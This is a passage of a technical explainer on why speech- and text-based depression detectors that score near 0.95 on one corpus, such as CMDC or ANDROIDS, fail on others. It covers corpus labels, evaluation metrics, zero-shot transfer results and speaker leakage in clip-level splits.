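# Why depression detectors that score near the ceiling on one speech or text corpus fail on others

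## The corpora, the labels and the scores

Automatic depression detection uses machine learning to judge, from a recording or transcript of a person's speech, whether that person is depressed. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that 332 million people have depression. Automation is appealing because diagnosis takes a trained clinician's time, whereas anyone with a telephone can record speech. Speech can also carry signs of depression. Depressed people tend to speak more slowly, pause for longer and vary their pitch less, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

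Researchers build a detector from a corpus, which is a collection of recordings or transcripts from one project, with one protocol and one way of labelling participants. They fit a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) to data from some of the participants and test it on the others. The result is the detector's in-domain score. Published detectors have in-domain scores of about 0.95 out of 1 on two public corpora, but the same detectors do little better than chance on other corpora. To judge such a score, a reader needs to know how the detector gets from a recording to a label, who the participants were, who decided which of them were depressed, and what the score measures.

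### From a recording to a label

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, process audio in a typical way. They convert every recording to a single channel at 16,000 samples a second and adjust it to the same average loudness. If a recording includes an interviewer's voice, they use the transcript to keep only the participant's speech.

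Researchers then convert the sound into numbers, commonly in one of two ways. One is a feature set such as eGeMAPS, which has 88 measurements of pitch, loudness and other properties, chosen in advance by voice specialists. The other is a speech encoder, a neural network such as WavLM or wav2vec 2.0 that has been pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. It turns each short stretch of audio into a vector, a long list of numbers that nobody chose in advance and that mostly have no name. Polak and colleagues cut long recordings into 30-second windows, average the vectors within each window, and then average across windows to get one vector per participant. The last step is logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

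Text detectors often average at a later stage. In a pipeline for Chinese interviews that Ishikawa and Duke reproduced, a language model turns each question and its answer into a vector, logistic regression gives each vector a probability, and the mean of the probabilities is the participant's score. The pipeline classifies participants who score 0.5 or more as depressed. This threshold is as much a part of the detector as the weights are.

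Speech recognition software may have produced the transcript. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) had to use it on two of their three corpora, because one had no transcripts and the other had transcripts of only the participants' speech. They checked the software against the existing transcripts and found a word error rate of 15.3%.

### Eight corpora

Most of the English data comes from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, or DAIC. In its first part, DAIC-WOZ, participants talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer with a stock of 191 prompts. A human operator controls her from another room, in a "Wizard of Oz" setup. Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on eight symptoms over the previous two weeks. Each symptom scores from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 24, and 10 or more is the usual cut-off for depression. *Language-model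 ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports that 57 of the 189 participants met that cut-off. The yes-or-no label supplied with the corpus gives 56.

The extended version, E-DAIC, adds 86 interviews in which software ran Ellie without an operator. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, used it for a competition and divided its 275 participants into 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing, with only operator-free interviews in the test set. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that the participants were recruited through advertisements and flyers, from the general population and from among veterans. E-DAIC includes the DAIC-WOZ participants, so a model trained on one corpus and tested on the other may well be tested on people who were in its training data. The number of depressed participants also depends on whether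 they are counted by label or by score. Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, list 66 by the corpus's own label, but 20 more in the same table have a score of 10 or above.

The remaining corpora are Chinese and Italian, and their labels come from different methods. CMDC uses the MINI, a structured diagnostic interview. Clinicians diagnosed the ANDROIDS patients by the criteria of the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, and the controls were matched to them by gender, age and education. PDCH consists of clinical consultations with severity ratings by clinicians on the 17-item Hamilton scale (HAMD-17). EATD uses the SDS, a self-rating questionnaire. Several of the counts below come from the dataset tables in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a review by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues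 (2025).

| Corpus | Language | Task | Participants | Depressed | Source of the label | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English | Interview with Ellie, human operator | 189 | 56 by label, 57 by score | PHQ-8 (self-report) | Liu and colleagues for the label |
| E-DAIC | English | Interview with Ellie, with or without operator | 275 | 66 by label, 86 by score | PHQ-8 (self-report) | Sadeghi and colleagues |
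| CMDC | Chinese | Clinical interview | 78 | 26 | MINI (diagnostic interview) | Fisher and colleagues |
| ANDROIDS, interview | Italian | Interview with few prompts | 116 | 64 | Clinicians' diagnosis | Watawana and colleagues |
| ANDROIDS, reading | Italian | Reading a short story aloud | 112 | 58 | Clinicians' diagnosis | Polak and colleagues |
| MODMA | Chinese | Interview and reading | 52 | 23 | Clinicians' diagnosis or PHQ-9 (accounts differ) | Liu and colleagues |
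| PDCH | Chinese | Clinical consultation | 62 | Depends on the cut-off | HAMD-17 (clinician's rating) | Ishikawa and Duke |
| EATD | Chinese | Answers to prompts | 162 | 30 | SDS (self-report) | Fisher and colleagues |
| MPDD, elderly | Chinese | Interview | 87 | 11 | PHQ-9 (self-report) | Polak and colleagues |
| MPDD, young | Chinese | Reading and self-introduction | 88 | 10 | PHQ-9 (self-report) | Polak and colleagues |

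These corpora are small, and the share of participants labelled "depressed" (the prevalence) ranges from 11% in the younger MPDD group to 55% in the ANDROIDS interviews. The MPDD figures would be higher under the corpus's original definition, which also counted mild depression, but Polak and colleagues raised the cut-off to make it consistent with the other corpora.

Some published descriptions of these corpora are inconsistent. The text of Liu and colleagues' paper gives 146 depressed people in DAIC-WOZ, which contradicts their own table. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025) gives E-DAIC 189 depressed participants and 86 others, but its breakdown by severity adds up to 86 depressed and 189 others. Papers also differ on how MODMA was labelled. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) describes PHQ-9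 scores, while *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) describes clinicians' diagnoses for a split of exactly the same sizes. The labels are probably clinicians' diagnoses, because Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues' review, *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2026), included only corpora with clinicians' assessments, and MODMA appeared in it most often.

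Papers that name the same corpus don't necessarily use the same participants. *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (2022) uses 142 of the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews because the test labels were not available. Both 2026 papers on MODMA also use E-DAIC, but only 122 of its participants, in a split of their own. Ishikawa and Duke used 36 of the 52 MODMA participants.

### What the scores count

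Ishikawa and Duke scored a detector on all 275 participants of E-DAIC, and its results show how the usual measures relate. The detector combined the transcripts with a large language model's estimate of the probability of depression. Its decisions were as follows.

| | Detector: depressed | Detector: not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| PHQ-8 below 10 | 34 | 155 | 189 |

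Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, (54 + 155) / 275 = 0.76. Precision is the share of people flagged as depressed who are depressed, 54 / (54 + 34) = 0.61. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of depressed people whom the detector flags, 54 / 86 = 0.63. Specificity is the share of people without depression whom the detector does not flag, 155 / 189 = 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, here 0.72.

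The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everybody. F1 is 0.62 for the depressed class and, by the same calculation with the classes exchanged, 0.82 for the non-depressed class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two scores, 0.72, regardless of how many people are in each class. Some papers report macro-F1 and others report the F1 of the depressed class alone, under similar names, although here the two differ by ten points on the same decisions.

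The macro-F1 expected by chance depends on the balance of classes in the corpus. On these 275 people, a program that flags nobody gets an accuracy of 0.69 and a macro-F1 of 0.41, and one that flags everybody gets a macro-F1 of 0.24. On a corpus with equal classes, both would get a macro-F1 of 0.33. A macro-F1 of 0.40 is therefore hard to interpret without the scores these two programs would get on the same participants.

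Precision depends heavily on prevalence. The World Health Organization estimates that 5.7% of adults have depression. Even if the detector kept its recall and specificity among adults in general, its precision would drop from 0.61 to 0.17, and about five of every six people it flagged would not be depressed.

Unlike these measures, AUROC doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed participant has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-depressed one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. E-DAIC has 86 people in one class and 189 in the other, which gives 16,254 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed participant. The detector above, with an AUROC of 0.768, ranks about 12,500 of these pairs correctly.

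A detector can rank people well and still label them badly. Ishikawa and Duke also tested the large language model's probabilities alone, without training on the corpus. These had a higher AUROC than the combined detector, 0.825, but the threshold that best separated the two classes was near 0.15. The conventional threshold of 0.5 would presumably have missed many depressed participants. Even with the lower threshold, which Ishikawa and Duke chose each time using the other participants, macro-F1 was 0.69, below that of the combined detector. Both measures are therefore useful when a model is tested on a new corpus. A low macro-F1 with a good AUROC points to a misplaced threshold, while an AUROC near 0.5 means the model ranks people no better than chance.

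### Cross-validation and what it leaves untested

The simplest way to test a detector is to hold out some participants, as the official division of E-DAIC does. A corpus of 50 or 200 participants leaves a very small test set, so many researchers use cross-validation instead. They divide the participants into, say, five groups or "folds", train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. At the extreme, each fold is a single person, which is how Ishikawa and Duke obtained their 275 decisions. The split should be participant-disjoint, meaning that no person appears in both training and test data.

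Cross-validation, done properly, estimates how well a detector would do on new people from the same project. It cannot estimate how well the detector would do outside that project, because every fold shares the same interviewer, questions, microphones, recruitment and labels. Suppose a project recorded its patients on a hospital ward and its controls in a university office. The hum of the ward's ventilation would then predict the label as well in the test fold as in the training folds. Adding folds or repeating the random split would not fix this, because the hum would still be in every fold.

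The hum is a shortcut, a regularity that predicts the label in one corpus but is not a sign of depression and may not hold elsewhere. The only direct test is to run the detector on another corpus. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues count this as external validation if the second dataset was collected independently, with no overlap in participants, site or period. They explicitly exclude cross-validation and test sets from the same source. Zero-shot transfer is a strict form of external validation in which the trained model runs on the new corpus without retraining or threshold adjustment.

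A detector can fail on a second corpus without having relied on a shortcut, because real signs of depression can differ between groups of people. The Donders Institute's *The language of depression isn’t universal* describes research on social media posts in which five themes, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, were associated with depression in White users. None of the five tracked the severity of depression in Black users. A detector built on the White users' posts could therefore pick up real signs of depression in that group and still be useless for Black users.

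A shortcut comes from how the project gathered its data, and it would disappear if all the participants had sat in the same room and answered the same questions. A real sign of depression that is specific to one group would remain. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary either the protocol or the people while keeping the other similar. Two existing corpora usually differ in both, so a drop in score alone is hard to interpret. The fixes also differ, because a shortcut has to be removed from the model, whereas a real sign specific to one group calls for more data from other groups.

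### What the reviews find

Fisher and colleagues pooled studies that detect depression from spoken or written language, taking one result per dataset. Mean accuracy over 43 studies was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.83). Balanced accuracy, available for only 16 studies, was 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78). Unequal classes can inflate accuracy, so a gap in this direction is expected, but its size of nine points is not a clean measure of that effect because the two sets of studies differ. In an extreme case from their table, a 2024 study by de Hond of emails from cancer patients had an accuracy of 0.925 and an AUROC of 0.54. Only 127 of the 4,070 patients were depressed, so answering "not depressed" every time would have been right for about 97% of them.

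Reviews of speech studies arrive at similar figures. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) covered 105 studies and extracted both the best and the worst result from each, since most papers try several models. The best results averaged 0.81 in accuracy and the worst 0.66. Fisher and colleagues had taken only the best model from each paper. Liu and colleagues report a pooled accuracy of 0.87 for deep learning on speech, but they used only the most accurate study for each dataset, eight in all, so their figure reflects the best results more than typical ones. In their table, accuracies on DAIC-WOZ alone range from 0.54 to 0.97 across sixteen studies.

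Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, excluded models built only on public corpora. For the remaining 15 models, they converted sensitivity and specificity into a correlation between prediction and label, which averaged 0.605. The average was higher when the label came from a clinician's diagnosis (0.688) than when it came from a questionnaire (0.500). So the success of text models does not depend on the public corpora alone, though this evidence comes from only eleven studies.

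Even so, the field depends heavily on DAIC. In the preprint by Fisher and colleagues, 73 of 129 performance estimates used DAIC or a corpus derived from it. Ishikawa and Duke quote the figure in the journal version, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, as 73 of 131. For speech, the share is a third of the studies in Maran and colleagues and 16 of 25 in Liu and colleagues. This doesn't directly affect the pooled accuracy of 0.80, which includes only one result per dataset, but much of what the field believes about which methods work best is based on the same few hundred Americans talking to Ellie.

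External validation is much rarer, and loose use of the word "external" makes it look more common than it is. Fisher and colleagues required studies that trained a model to have tested it on "an external sample", but they accepted cross-validation as meeting that requirement. They exempted large language models that classified the text directly. Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, write that eight of their ten studies tested only on data from the source they had trained on, yet their table marks four as externally validated. Two of those four used only DAIC interviews, which may explain the mismatch.

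Muntean-Codrea and colleagues used a stricter definition of external validation and found it in 12 of 37 evaluations of voice-based detectors. The median evaluation had 118 participants, and the median reported F1 was 0.856. They had excluded studies that relied on self-report labels or let the same speaker into training and test data, so external validation could well be rarer in the literature at large. In nine of the twelve, researchers tested a fixed model on a second existing corpus. In the other three, they tested a model specified in advance on an independent group of patients recruited for the purpose.

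## Run the model unchanged on other corpora

Running a fixed model on a second existing corpus is the form of external validation that takes the least work, because someone has already recorded and labelled the participants. It is also easy to do in a way that makes the model look better than it is.

### How the test works

A researcher trains the detector on one corpus, the source, and tests it on another, the target. In zero-shot transfer, the researcher does not adjust the weights, the threshold, the scaling of the inputs, or the rule that combines many answers or audio windows into one score. The researcher runs the detector on the target and stores a score and a predicted label for each participant before looking up who is depressed.

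The target corpus's labels can influence the result even without retraining. A researcher who tries six detectors on the target and reports the best one has used those labels to choose it. Picking the threshold that gives the best F1 on the target also uses them. Unlabelled target data can also raise the score. Some researchers rescale each measurement to its range in the target corpus, which removes part of the difference between microphones, but a doctor with a single new patient has no such range.

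The detector should make one decision per participant. *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models* reports that each person in MODMA answers 18 interview questions, so 36 participants supply 648 answers. One person's answers resemble each other and share a label, so treating all 648 as independent cases would make the result look far more precise than it is.

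At least one target corpus should be in the same language as the source corpus. If a Chinese text detector is tested only on English and Italian corpora and fails, the change of language alone could be the reason.

### Early attempts

Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, trained models on German speech from the 2014 Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC). They applied them to conversations between clinicians and patients hospitalized for suicide risk, recorded at admission and again at release. The two corpora differed in language, setting, speakers and recording conditions, but some models' predictions still correlated with the patients' Hamilton scores and with the order of the recordings.

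This was encouraging, but a result that holds only for "some models" is weak, because testing many models can produce a few correlations by chance. A correlation is also calculated without a threshold, so it doesn't show that any model could have labelled the patients correctly.

In *Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers*, Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues used one Australian, one American and one German corpus, with 30, 19 and 16 people per class. The task was easier than usual because they compared severely depressed people with people who had few or no symptoms. Within each corpus, balanced accuracy was 83%, 82% and 97%. They then trained on one or two of the corpora and tested on the rest, in six combinations. Balanced accuracy fell to between 40% and 58%, where chance is 50%. In two of the six combinations it was exactly 50%, the score a classifier gets by giving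 everyone the same label. Accuracy fell this far even though they had rescaled the measurements within each corpus, a help that a strict zero-shot test would not allow.

When Alghowinem and colleagues pooled the corpora and held out one person at a time, balanced accuracy recovered to about 79% on average. They took this as evidence that their approach generalises. However, the training data always included other people from the held-out person's corpus, so this was closer to a larger in-domain test than to external validation.

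### Two detectors with scores near 0.95

In May 2026, Ishikawa and Duke published the fullest zero-shot test so far. They describe it as the first systematic external evaluation of detectors built on CMDC and ANDROIDS. They took one public pipeline for each corpus, confirmed its in-domain score, and ran it on four other corpora. They always labelled a participant as depressed if the pipeline's output was 0.5 or more, a threshold they had fixed in advance.

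The CMDC detector is the text pipeline from Xia's 2026 preprint. It averages the probabilities for a person's answers. Xia reported an F1 of about 0.96 and an AUROC of about 0.97. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced it with five-fold participant-disjoint cross-validation and got an F1 of about 0.95 and an AUROC of about 0.98, so errors in their copy are unlikely to explain its results on other corpora. Xia's title describes the way of combining answers as "dataset-specific", which suggests it may not transfer to other datasets.

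Daly and Olukoya's 2025 ANDROIDS detector has an audio branch and a text branch, which each produce a result, and a final "fusion" step that combines the two. They reported an accuracy of 94.3% and an F1 of 94.5%. Ishikawa and Duke reconstructed the result for the interviews from the prediction files Daly and Olukoya had released, and got a macro-F1 of 0.955 and an accuracy of 0.958, again with a participant-disjoint split.

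This is well above the scores reported in *The Androids Corpus* (Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli, 2023), the paper that introduced the corpus. There, a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step) got an F1 of 0.847 on the interviews, using simple measurements of loudness, pitch and spectrum. A linear classifier using the averages of the same measurements got 0.736.

On other corpora, Xia's detector had the following results. PDCH appears three times because Ishikawa and Duke tried three cut-offs on its Hamilton scale.

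| Target for Xia's CMDC text detector | Language | Participants | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | Chinese | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH, score of 8 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, score of 17 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, score of 24 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS | Italian | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

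Ishikawa and Duke base their main claim on MODMA and PDCH, which are in the same language as CMDC, and treat the other two corpora as supplementary. The ANDROIDS detector was trained on an Italian corpus and tested only on corpora in other languages, so its results mix the effect of language with the effects of other differences between the corpora. Each cell below gives macro-F1 first and AUROC second.

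| Target for Daly and Olukoya's ANDROIDS detector | Participants | Audio | Text | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 78 | 0.647 / 0.768 | 0.400 / 0.288 | 0.400 / 0.630 |
| E-DAIC | 275 (text: 274) | 0.250 / 0.518 | 0.243 / 0.553 | 0.238 / 0.524 |
| MODMA | 36 | 0.390 / 0.482 | 0.265 / 0.378 | 0.265 / 0.425 |
| PDCH | 62 | 0.472 / 0.625 | 0.424 / 0.468 | 0.503 / 0.520 |

Labelling people by coin toss would give a higher macro-F1 than most of these scores. On E-DAIC it gives about 0.48, twice the score of either detector. Most of these low scores have a simpler explanation than the detectors having learned something actively wrong.

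### When everyone gets the same label

The number 0.265 appears three times in the tables, for two detectors trained on different data in different languages. The numbers 0.400 and 0.238 each appear twice. A short calculation, which is not Ishikawa and Duke's, accounts for these repetitions.

Suppose a detector gives all N participants the same label, and n of them really belong to that class. For that class, precision is n/N and recall is 1, so

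F1 = 2 × (n/N) × 1 / (n/N + 1) = 2n / (n + N)

The detector never uses the other label, so the F1 of the other class is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two:

macro-F1 = n / (n + N)

This formula reproduces ten of the eighteen external scores to three decimal places.

| Target | N | n | n / (n + N) | Detectors with this score | Label that everyone got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | 36 | 13 | 13/49 = 0.265 | CMDC text; ANDROIDS text and fusion | Probably "not depressed" |
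| PDCH, 8 or more | 62 | 9 | 9/71 = 0.127 | CMDC text | "Not depressed" |
| PDCH, 17 or more | 62 | 35 | 35/97 = 0.361 | CMDC text | "Not depressed" |
| PDCH, 24 or more | 62 | 50 | 50/112 = 0.446 | CMDC text | "Not depressed" |
| E-DAIC | 275 | 86 | 86/361 = 0.238 | CMDC text; ANDROIDS fusion | "Depressed" |
| CMDC | 78 | 52 | 52/130 = 0.400 | ANDROIDS text and fusion | "Not depressed" |

The match is most convincing for E-DAIC and CMDC, because their class sizes come from other sources. E-DAIC has 86 people with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, so a score of 86/361 (0.238) means that the detectors labelled everyone as depressed. Under the corpus's own label, 66 participants are depressed, and labelling everyone as depressed would give only 66/341 (0.194), which does not fit. *Uncertainty aware domain incremental learning for cross domain depression detection* reports 26 patients and 52 healthy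 controls in CMDC, so a score of 52/130 (0.400) means that the detectors flagged nobody. Flagging everybody would have given 0.250.

For PDCH, the argument is less direct because the class sizes in the table come from the scores themselves. A higher cut-off leaves more people below it, and n rises with the cut-off, from 9 to 35 to 50. So n must be the number of people who do not count as depressed, and Xia's detector must have put everyone in that class. At the lowest cut-off, it therefore missed all 53 depressed participants.

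MODMA is the least certain case. *MODMA dataset* (2020) reports speech recordings from 23 patients and 29 controls, and Ishikawa and Duke used 36 of these people. If they kept all 23 patients, they used 13 controls, and a score of 13/49 means that the detector labelled everyone "not depressed". They could also have used 13 patients and 23 controls, in which case the same score means that it labelled everyone as depressed. The first reading is more likely, because it includes all the patients and because Xia's detector also flagged nobody in PDCH, the other Chinese target.

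Some of the remaining scores nearly fit the same pattern. The ANDROIDS audio branch has a macro-F1 of 0.250 on E-DAIC, exactly what a detector would get if it correctly labelled two people as not depressed and labelled everyone else as depressed. Xia's detector scored 0.420 on ANDROIDS, so it must have used both labels, because a single label for all 116 people would give 0.310 or 0.356. A coin toss would still do better, scoring about 0.50 on that corpus.

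On PDCH, Xia's detector gave the same 62 answers under each definition of depression. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.127 to 0.446 as the definition got stricter because "not depressed" became the right answer for more people, not because the detector was better at recognising severe cases. Meanwhile, its AUROC fell from 0.564 to 0.422. The ANDROIDS text branch gave everyone one label on both CMDC and MODMA, so its higher macro-F1 on CMDC (0.400, compared with 0.265 on MODMA) doesn't mean it worked better there.

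### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

If a detector gives everyone the same label, its scores may still rank people correctly. In symbols, with x for a person's vector, w for the weights and b for a constant, logistic regression gives:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Suppose a new set of questions, or a different style of transcription, adds the same vector d to every participant's x. Then w·x changes by w·d for everyone. The order of the participants stays the same, but if the change is large, all their probabilities fall on one side of 0.5 and the threshold no longer separates them. In Xia's pipeline this holds only roughly, because the final score is an average of several such probabilities.

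The weights may instead pick out properties that are unrelated to depression in the target corpus. The ranking is then useless at any threshold, so refitting the threshold on some of the target's participants may correct the first kind of failure but not this one.

Xia's detector seems to have failed on MODMA because of its threshold. It gave everyone the same label, although its AUROC was 0.672. On PDCH it seems to have lost the ranking as well, with AUROCs of 0.442 and 0.422 at the two stricter cut-offs.

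With so few participants, however, these figures are very uncertain. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of A from the number of depressed participants, p, and of non-depressed participants, q:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (q − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (p × q)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For MODMA, with A = 0.672, p = 23 and q = 13, the standard error is 0.091. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.49 to 0.85. Exchanging the two class sizes hardly changes it. So the detector may have kept a good ranking on MODMA, or it may have kept none at all.

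The same calculation for PDCH, with the class sizes from the table, gives intervals of 0.37 to 0.76, 0.30 to 0.59 and 0.25 to 0.60, from the lowest cut-off to the highest. All three include 0.5, so they are not good evidence that Xia's detector ranks these patients better or worse than chance. On E-DAIC, which is much larger, the interval is 0.50 to 0.65, so any ability to rank English speakers is slight.

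The clearest reversal is the ANDROIDS text branch on CMDC, where its AUROC is 0.288 (interval about 0.17 to 0.40), so depressed participants tended to get lower scores than healthy ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.712, but no one could know to do that without the labels. Ishikawa and Duke warn against taking this as a failure of text detectors in general, because the branch uses a language model for Italian sentiment and the transcripts are in Chinese.

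A researcher who chose the fused detector for its 0.955 on ANDROIDS would have got worse results on most of the other corpora than with its audio branch alone. On CMDC, adding the text branch lowers the AUROC from 0.768 to 0.630. Fusion also has the lower AUROC on MODMA and PDCH, and on E-DAIC both versions are close to chance.

### Where transfer works

The audio branch's result on CMDC is the only clear success in the two tables. Its macro-F1 of 0.647 is far above the 0.400 from giving every speaker the same label, and the interval for its AUROC runs from about 0.65 to 0.89. So a detector trained on Italian voices ranked Chinese speakers well, and its threshold worked acceptably.

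The model did less well on three other corpora. Its AUROC was 0.625 on PDCH, 0.518 on E-DAIC and 0.482 on MODMA. PDCH has 62 people, and its interval includes 0.5 whichever cut-off applies. The MODMA result weakens one possible explanation, that audio transfers when both corpora compare diagnosed patients with healthy controls. ANDROIDS, CMDC and MODMA all make that comparison, while E-DAIC does not. MODMA's interval of 0.28 to 0.68 is too wide to settle the question, but it makes an AUROC as high as the one on CMDC unlikely.

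Successful transfer also does not prove that the detector has found a sign of depression. If two projects both recorded their patients in a clinic and their controls somewhere quieter, a detector that had learned the sound of the clinic would work on both corpora. Even when a difference between patients and controls is easy to see, its cause can be unclear. In ANDROIDS, interviews with patients lasted 199 seconds on average and interviews with controls 268. Tao and colleagues report no statistically significant difference, but with the standard deviations they give, 99 and 45 seconds, the gap is about five standard errors. Patients may have said less because they were depressed, or the interviewers may have kept interviews with patients short.

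*SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark that covers several clinical conditions, reports a more hopeful result. It tests "probes", small classifiers that take their input from a speech encoder. Probes trained on recordings of emotional speech reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.75 on depression, whereas the best probe trained on the depression data itself reached only 0.65. Emotional speech may well share vocal features with depressed speech. However, each transfer figure comes from the best of several encoders, which was picked using the depression dataset's labels, and AUROC doesn't show whether a decision threshold would carry over. The benchmark also gives a reason not to choose a detector by its in-domain score, since in about half of all pairs of source and target, the encoder that did best within the target dataset was not the one that transferred best to it.

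Ishikawa and Duke treat the comparison between AUROC and labels on the small corpora as descriptive, and they don't claim to show why the model fails on each target corpus. The possible causes they list include language, interview framing, the definition of depression, class balance, recording environment, participants and preprocessing. Most pairs of corpora differ in several of these at once, even when the language is the same. For instance, CMDC interviews use 12 standard questions, while a third of MODMA's 18 questions are about pleasant things, such as the best gift the person ever received.

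## Check that the in-domain score was sound

If a detector scores 0.95 on its own corpus and does little better than chance on another, the 0.95 may have been too high to begin with. Researchers can inflate an in-domain score without noticing if they test a model on people whose speech was in its training data, or if they try many models on a small test set and report only the best result.

### How a clip reveals its speaker

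Depression corpora have few participants but long recordings, so many researchers cut the recordings into clips to get more training examples. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Depression recognition using voice-based pre-training model*, did this with DAIC-WOZ. They joined every five consecutive sentences of a participant's speech into a clip, which produced 6,545 clips from 189 interviews, and gave each clip its speaker's label. They then split the clips at random, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and trained a detector based on wav2vec 2.0. The detector labelled 96.5% of the test clips correctly, whereas labelling every clip "not depressed" would have been right for about 69%.

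The average participant supplied 35 clips, of which about 21 went into training and 7 into the test set. The chance that all 35 missed the training set is 0.4³⁵, less than one in ten trillion, so the training data almost certainly included every test speaker. All the clips from one person have the same label, so a model can get a test clip right by matching its voice to one in the training data and repeating that speaker's label. This effect, called speaker leakage, inflates the score even if the voice contains no sign of depression.

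*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* uses Parkinson's disease to illustrate the problem. If a small dataset has several records per person and researchers split the records at random, any feature that identifies a person will appear to diagnose the disease, even nose length. The discussion followed *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017), which argued that test data should differ from training data in the same way that data from future patients will.

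Papers seldom report this fault, but the size of the test set is often a clue. Huang and colleagues tested on 1,309 items from a corpus of 189 people. Their three sets also contain exactly 60%, 20% and 20% of the clips, which would be unlikely if they had assigned whole participants, because people supply different numbers of clips. The fault is easy to avoid. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* uses a standard routine, StratifiedGroupKFold, which keeps each participant's clips together and gives every part of the split a similar share of depressed people.

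wav2vec 2.0 does much worse on the same corpus when the training and test sets share no participants. In *Speech Depression Screening via Multi-Scale Feature Enhancement and Emotion-Aware Contrastive Learning*, Chen and Wu (2026) used the official DAIC-WOZ split, with 47 test participants, and averaged the scores of each person's clips. Their basic wav2vec 2.0 detector had an accuracy of 0.553, and their most elaborate acoustic version had 0.702. But 33 of the 47 participants were not depressed, so calling everyone "not depressed" also gives 0.702. When Chen and Wu retrained the elaborate version from three random starting points, it called everyone "not depressed" every time. The original run had an AUROC of 0.541, with a confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.72 by the Hanley–McNeil formula.

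Chen and Wu's detectors also differed in design from Huang and colleagues', used clips of a different length, and made one decision per person. Leakage may therefore not explain the whole gap between 96.5% and 70%.

### The same test clips with and without familiar speakers

In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that isolates the effect. They prepared DAIC-WOZ in the same way, again with 6,545 clips, and set aside 38 speakers. They tested every model on half of each of these speakers' clips, 714 in all. They then built two training sets of 5,117 clips each. The first contained only clips from the other 151 speakers. For the second, they replaced 714 of those clips with the unused half of the test speakers' clips. The test set and the amount of training data stayed the same, so only the overlap in speakers changed.

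| Model | Encoder weights | Accuracy, no overlap | Accuracy, overlap | Speakers identified, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Fixed | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Fixed | 64.47% | 76.26% | 96.22% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Fixed | 57.28% | 62.32% | 8.26% |
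| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

Without the overlap, the second model's accuracy fell from 97.65% to 58.74%. Adversarial training, which penalises an encoder for keeping information that identifies the speaker, raised it only to 62.36% and lowered accuracy in three of the six models.

Accuracy is the measure to rely on here, because six of the 24 macro-F1 values in the paper are higher than the corresponding accuracy, which is impossible. Let a be the number of depressed clips that a model labels correctly, d the number of non-depressed clips that it labels correctly, and e the number of errors. Then

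macro-F1 = a / (2a + e) + d / (2d + e) ≤ (a + d) / (a + d + e) = accuracy

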